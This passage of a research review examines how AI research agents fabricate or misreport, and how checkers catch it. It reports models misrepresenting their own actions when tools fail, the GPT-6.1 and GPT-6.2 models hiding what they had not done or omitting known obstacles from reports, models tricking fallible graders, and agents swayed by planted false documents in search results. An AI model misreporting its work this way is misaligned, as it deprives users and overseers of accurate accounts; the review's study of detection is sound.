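*FARCA* (2026) notes that rewarding only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and fabricated steps. In more than a third of the successful runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent relied on an error but would still have received full reward for its final answer.

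*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the reasoning as well as the final answer. The method splits the chain of thought into sentences, has a language model judge whether a set of evidence supports each one, and combines these judgments with the score for the final answer. The added reward also makes training steadier. When a model seldom gets a hard question right, a reward for the answer alone is nearly always zero, so what the model learns depends on the few attempts that happen to succeed.

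KnowRL checks the individual facts in the reasoning and combines the results into one score for the whole run. *FARCA* points out that if 19 of 20 claims are true, the run gets a high score, and training reinforces the false claim along with the others. It tries to reward the specific claims that deserve credit and to allow for unreliable checks. It reports significantly better factuality with little or no loss in reasoning ability.

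If every unsupported sentence in the chain of thought lowers the reward, a model might learn to leave out its guesses while still relying on them in the answer. Guesses are a normal part of solving a problem, even when they turn out to be wrong.

None of these experiments trained an agent to write long reports with citations and then counted its false citations. Yin and colleagues came closest, training a model to use tools but not rewarding it for reporting that a tool was missing.

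### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI did reward that kind of admission when it trained gpt-5-thinking. Earlier reasoning models had often invented information when a tool was unreliable. OpenAI recreated this situation by disabling tools or making them return error codes. It also removed essential material from requests, such as the image a question was about, and gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome, such as missing network access.

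OpenAI then measured how often responses were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

These differences are large, but OpenAI changed much else between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, including adding training meant to reduce factual errors. It published no results for a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without the reward for admitting failure. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of unanswerable and poorly specified questions, the share that the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The training may have taught the model to recognize a few familiar kinds of failure more than to admit ignorance in general.

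OpenAI's explanation resembles the rater-limited one. OpenAI says that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. But its remedy changed two things at once. OpenAI had deliberately made the task impossible, so the grader could know that it was, and the honest response earned credit. Both explanations predict that this would work, so the result doesn't favor either one. The remedy would also be hard to reproduce for an ordinary research question, where nobody knows in advance whether the answer is on the web.

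More recent models still have trouble reporting on their own work. OpenAI canceled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI faced a choice between making it persistent and keeping it within authorized limits. Rewarding persistence might make a model less willing to admit failure, but the report doesn't establish that this happened.

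A similar problem appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "Blocker Deception." In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the new models do this more or less often than gpt-5-thinking or o3.

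Omissions like these may be harder to train away than the failures in the broken-tool tests. A model whose browsing tool doesn't work has to invent the whole answer or withhold it, but a model missing one file out of thirty can do most of the work and hand over something that looks complete. A grader who doesn't know about the missing file has no reason to mark the answer down.

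## Trials of tools that check citations and claims

Developers can stop a model from citing dead links without retraining it, either by giving it a tool that tests each link or by running a checker over the finished report. Researchers have tried both approaches on links, references and whole claims. The gains are largest for links, which a short program can test, and smallest when the source itself is false.

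### Links

Rao and colleagues, who audited the links in deep research reports, also wrote urlhealth, a link checker in 83 lines of Python. It labels an address "live" if the page loads. For a "not found" error, it uses the audit's method to separate stale links from likely hallucinated ones. It labels any other error "unknown." Three models with web search each used the tool while answering 435 questions from experts, and could replace bad links over several rounds.

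| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Status unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is an excellent result for such a simple program, even allowing for the links in the last column. Most of those lead to paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 links of this kind in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same holds for the final answers, the true share of broken links was about 1.5% to 3%.

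It's less clear how much of GPT-5.1's improvement came from the tool. Its starting rate of 16.0% is oddly high, since only 8.5% of its links were dead in the main audit, which counted more kinds of error. Of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed while it had the tool, only 2.4% seem to have been broken, so rejecting those can explain about two points of the 15-point drop. The rest must have come from proposing better links, perhaps because the model was more selective when it expected to check them.

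A small model, gpt-5-nano, did much worse. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. Some invented addresses remained after 14 rounds of correction. Access to a checker evidently doesn't help much if the model can't act on the results.

Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the replacement links supported the claims. For example, an agent that learns its link to the "Orrinmouth Harbour Board Annual Review" is dead could substitute the town council's home page, which loads, and the report would pass the check with no better evidence than before. This could leave the reader worse off, because a dead link is at least a warning. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the links already worked, but the pages often didn't support the claims.

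### References

A reference has more parts to check than a link, but publishers' databases hold the correct values for most of those parts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. The models searched the web 97% of the time, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

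Most of the errors were omissions, with about 10% of the fields missing and 1.8% invented. The models got 93% of the fields right for highly cited papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that they relied on memory even when they searched.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used a program that copies the publisher's record for a paper without using a language model. When a model revised its finished reference against this record, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%. Letting the model call the program while it was still writing helped less and made 4.8% of the fields worse, compared with 0.8% when it revised afterward.

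The gain may be somewhat overstated, because much of the answer key came from the same program. The researchers compared its records with other databases where they could, but they had no second source for materials science. If the publisher's record was wrong, the revised reference would match the answer key and still be wrong. Coverage was also uneven. The program found a valid record for only 49% of the medical papers, largely because of paywalls.

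Journals and reviewers, by contrast, need to find false references in finished manuscripts. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of five agents for this. The first extracts the references from a PDF. The second looks for each one in a store of references that the system has already verified. If it isn't there, a third agent searches the web, and a fourth searches scholarly sources if the web results aren't enough. The fifth compares the evidence with the reference. The system labels a reference fake if no such work exists, or if the work is real but details such as the authors or journal don't match.

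The team tested it on 3,356 references from real manuscripts and public databases, which they had labeled by hand with the help of a search model.

| Checker | Fake references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |

CiteAudit's overall accuracy was 94.9%, close to its 96.6% on a larger set, where the researchers made the fakes by altering real references. GPT-5.2 did almost as well on the larger set and didn't wrongly flag any of its 3,586 real references, but it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the real-world set. The real references in the larger set came from clean official records, while those in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and inconsistent formatting. A checker's false alarm rate on clean data is therefore a poor guide to how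 it will perform on a real bibliography.

About 14% of the references in the real-world test were fake, and three-quarters of CiteAudit's flags were correct. Nonexistent works are much rarer in ordinary papers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central was 0.27% of references. At that rate, CiteAudit would catch about 257 of the 270 nonexistent works in 100,000 references, but it would also wrongly flag about 5,100 real ones. (It would correctly flag some real works with wrong details too.)

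Whether this false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how journals use the flags. An author with 50 genuine references would get two or three false alarms and could clear them in a few minutes. But if a journal automatically rejected every paper with a flag, it would turn away more than 90% of honest authors with lists of that length, assuming the errors are independent.

Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. If researchers and reviewers often fail to check references carefully, ordinary readers are unlikely to click on 40 links in a report. This is a good argument for running the check automatically before the report reaches them.

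### Can experts tell whether a claim is true?

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists can check research reports. Doctoral students wrote research questions on subjects in which they had published, and three deep research systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote reports on these questions. Each student chose three reports they felt confident checking and judged a sample of the claims.

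The samples included 143 hidden test claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues had altered 120 of them to add the kinds of errors research agents make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported.

The experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. The experts missed between 33 and 56 of these errors, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they judged correctly. They had reason to be careful, since they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

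This is strong evidence for the first half of the rater-limited explanation, that the people grading reports can't reliably check the facts. The planted errors may have been harder to spot than natural ones, but a typical rater also knows less about the subject than these students did and has less time. The experiment doesn't test the second half, that models fabricate because raters can't reliably check the facts.

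The experts then reviewed an AI fact-checker's verdicts and evidence and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, then to 85.3% and 90.9% in two further rounds with better checkers. The table shows the first round, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Expert's first answer | AI checker | Claims | Expert's answer after review |
|---|---|---|---|
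| Right | Right | 64 | Right on all 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Right on 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | Right on 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Right on none |

The experts accepted most of the checker's valid corrections and rejected most of its mistakes, getting 115 answers right, compared with 104 for the checker alone. But they corrected none of the errors they shared with it. The procedure reopens a claim only if the checker disputes the current label, so shared errors remain until a better checker is used. No comparison group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the claims.

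Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind with people closer to ordinary raters. Crowd workers judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and were right 75.1% of the time. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the other 280 with the help of its search results and quoted evidence.

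Showing raters the AI's conclusions was less useful than showing them only the evidence. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had misjudged. Raters who saw only the evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, they were 82.7% accurate unaided and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

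These results also make the rater-limited explanation less convincing for newer models. Developers no longer have to rely on unaided people, because an AI checker with search can outperform them, as OpenAI reported of its own grader for GPT-5. But neither Huang and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues trained a model on their improved verdicts, so their studies don't show how much fabrication better grading would remove.

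### Automatic fact-checkers

To check a claim, DeepFact-Eval, the strongest checker in the DeepFact experiment, reads the whole report for context, then finds relevant documents and summarizes them. It then searches each document for details that the summary may have left out, and looks for more documents if the evidence is insufficient. It agreed with the final labels on 87.2% of claims with GPT-5 and on 83.4% with the older GPT-4.1. Four earlier fact-checkers scored between 52.5% and 58.5%, mostly because they looked for a short passage that confirmed the claim, while the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document.

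These scores probably favor DeepFact-Eval, because the experts had revised the labels after reading its arguments. It also did well on two benchmarks that it had no part in creating, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and raised their estimates of its accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. The true accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because they did not review the cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed, and any errors that the two shared still counted as correct.

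*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that some labels in fact-checking benchmarks are wrong. The researchers collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each pairing a statement with a document that might support it. They ran four language models on the examples and used other model judgments to find cases where a model disagreed with the label but gave a plausible argument. People then examined these 344 cases and found that the label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in 68.

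At least 6.7% of all the examples were mislabeled and 9.1% were ambiguous, even though Seo and colleagues had already filtered out unverifiable statements. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small specialized model, from second place to fifth among the checkers, behind larger models that had originally scored lower.

Many of the ambiguous cases depended on how much a checker should infer. In one, the document called a football team "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils," a nickname for Manchester United. A checker would accept the statement only if it could use outside knowledge of the nickname. Other cases depended on rounding or on a phrase with two meanings. In the first round of review, the two people assigned to each case agreed only 52.4% of the time, and better search can't settle disagreements like these.

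Checking every claim is affordable for important reports but not yet for routine ones. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 per claim, or $42 per report, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about $13 per claim at the roughly $30 an hour that the outside experts earned. That is more than ten times the cost of checking claims automatically one at a time.

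A person would still need to check the output. The GPT-4.1 version rejected about 12% of the supported claims in the benchmark, so a report with 200 supported claims might get 24 false alarms. The benchmark's claims were unusually difficult, so the rate should be lower for a typical report.

Paywalls limit any checker that needs to read the source. On a benchmark of miscited papers described by Rao and colleagues, a checking system was nearly perfect when it could read the cited paper, but its accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where many journals charge for access and errors can be especially harmful.

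### When the source is false

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, points out that no benchmark traces a claim all the way through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle unreliable sources by planting false documents among their search results. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. A language model then generated documents supporting that conclusion in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, with authors at institutions of varying prestige. They kept only the documents that five models with web search all identified as misleading, which left 5,933.

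Two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each ran with three language models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it only quoted or refuted it. Without the planted documents, no report adopted the conclusion. With one planted document, 54.7% did. Adding more documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

Agents adopted the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents appeared before the research began, and 85.5% of the time when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false document early has more chances to find contrary evidence, so a check just before writing might be especially valuable. Agents also adopted the conclusion more often when the documents looked like papers (61.0%) than when they looked like social media posts (37.5%).

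Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted the conclusion, 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't modify its search system, so they supplied the documents as local files. Gemini may have relied on these more than on pages it found itself, although it adopted the conclusion only 8% of the time when the documents came from low-prestige institutions.

These rates don't estimate how often agents repeat falsehoods in ordinary use, because the experiment put the false documents where the agents were likely to find them. But the agents readily accepted a single source, which is worrying because one bad paper or convincing press release could have the same effect on the open web.

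Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses with DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other reliable sources confirmed it. The other was a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and made corrections.

| Defense | False conclusions adopted, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
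| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The agent with the best result improved greatly but still accepted the false conclusion in 15% of its reports. For the weakest model, Intern-S1-Pro, using both defenses was slightly worse than using either alone.

The checking agent used the same language model as the agent that wrote the report. It also searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. A checker with a different model and its own search engine might do better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

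All three models that powered the agents were among the five that had identified every document as misleading. They could evidently recognize the falsehoods when that was their only task and the search results were clean, but they often failed to do so during a long research task. The experiment can't separate the effect of contaminated search results from the effect of having other work to do. The instruction to verify lowered the adoption rate without cleaning up the search results, which suggests that having other work matters. Hirsch and colleagues saw something similar when one added sentence improved the citations in AI-Q's reports.

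A writer and a checker can share an error even when nobody has planted one. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an agent that searched an archive for documents dated 1920. The search matched 4,772 documents but displayed only the first 20, and the agent answered that the archive had exactly 20. When the search output included a notice that thousands more documents matched, three AI verifiers rejected the answer. Without the notice, the verifiers made the same mistake as the agent. A stronger verifier would not necessarily help, because the missing information was not in anything it received. It would have to run the search again or query the archive another way.
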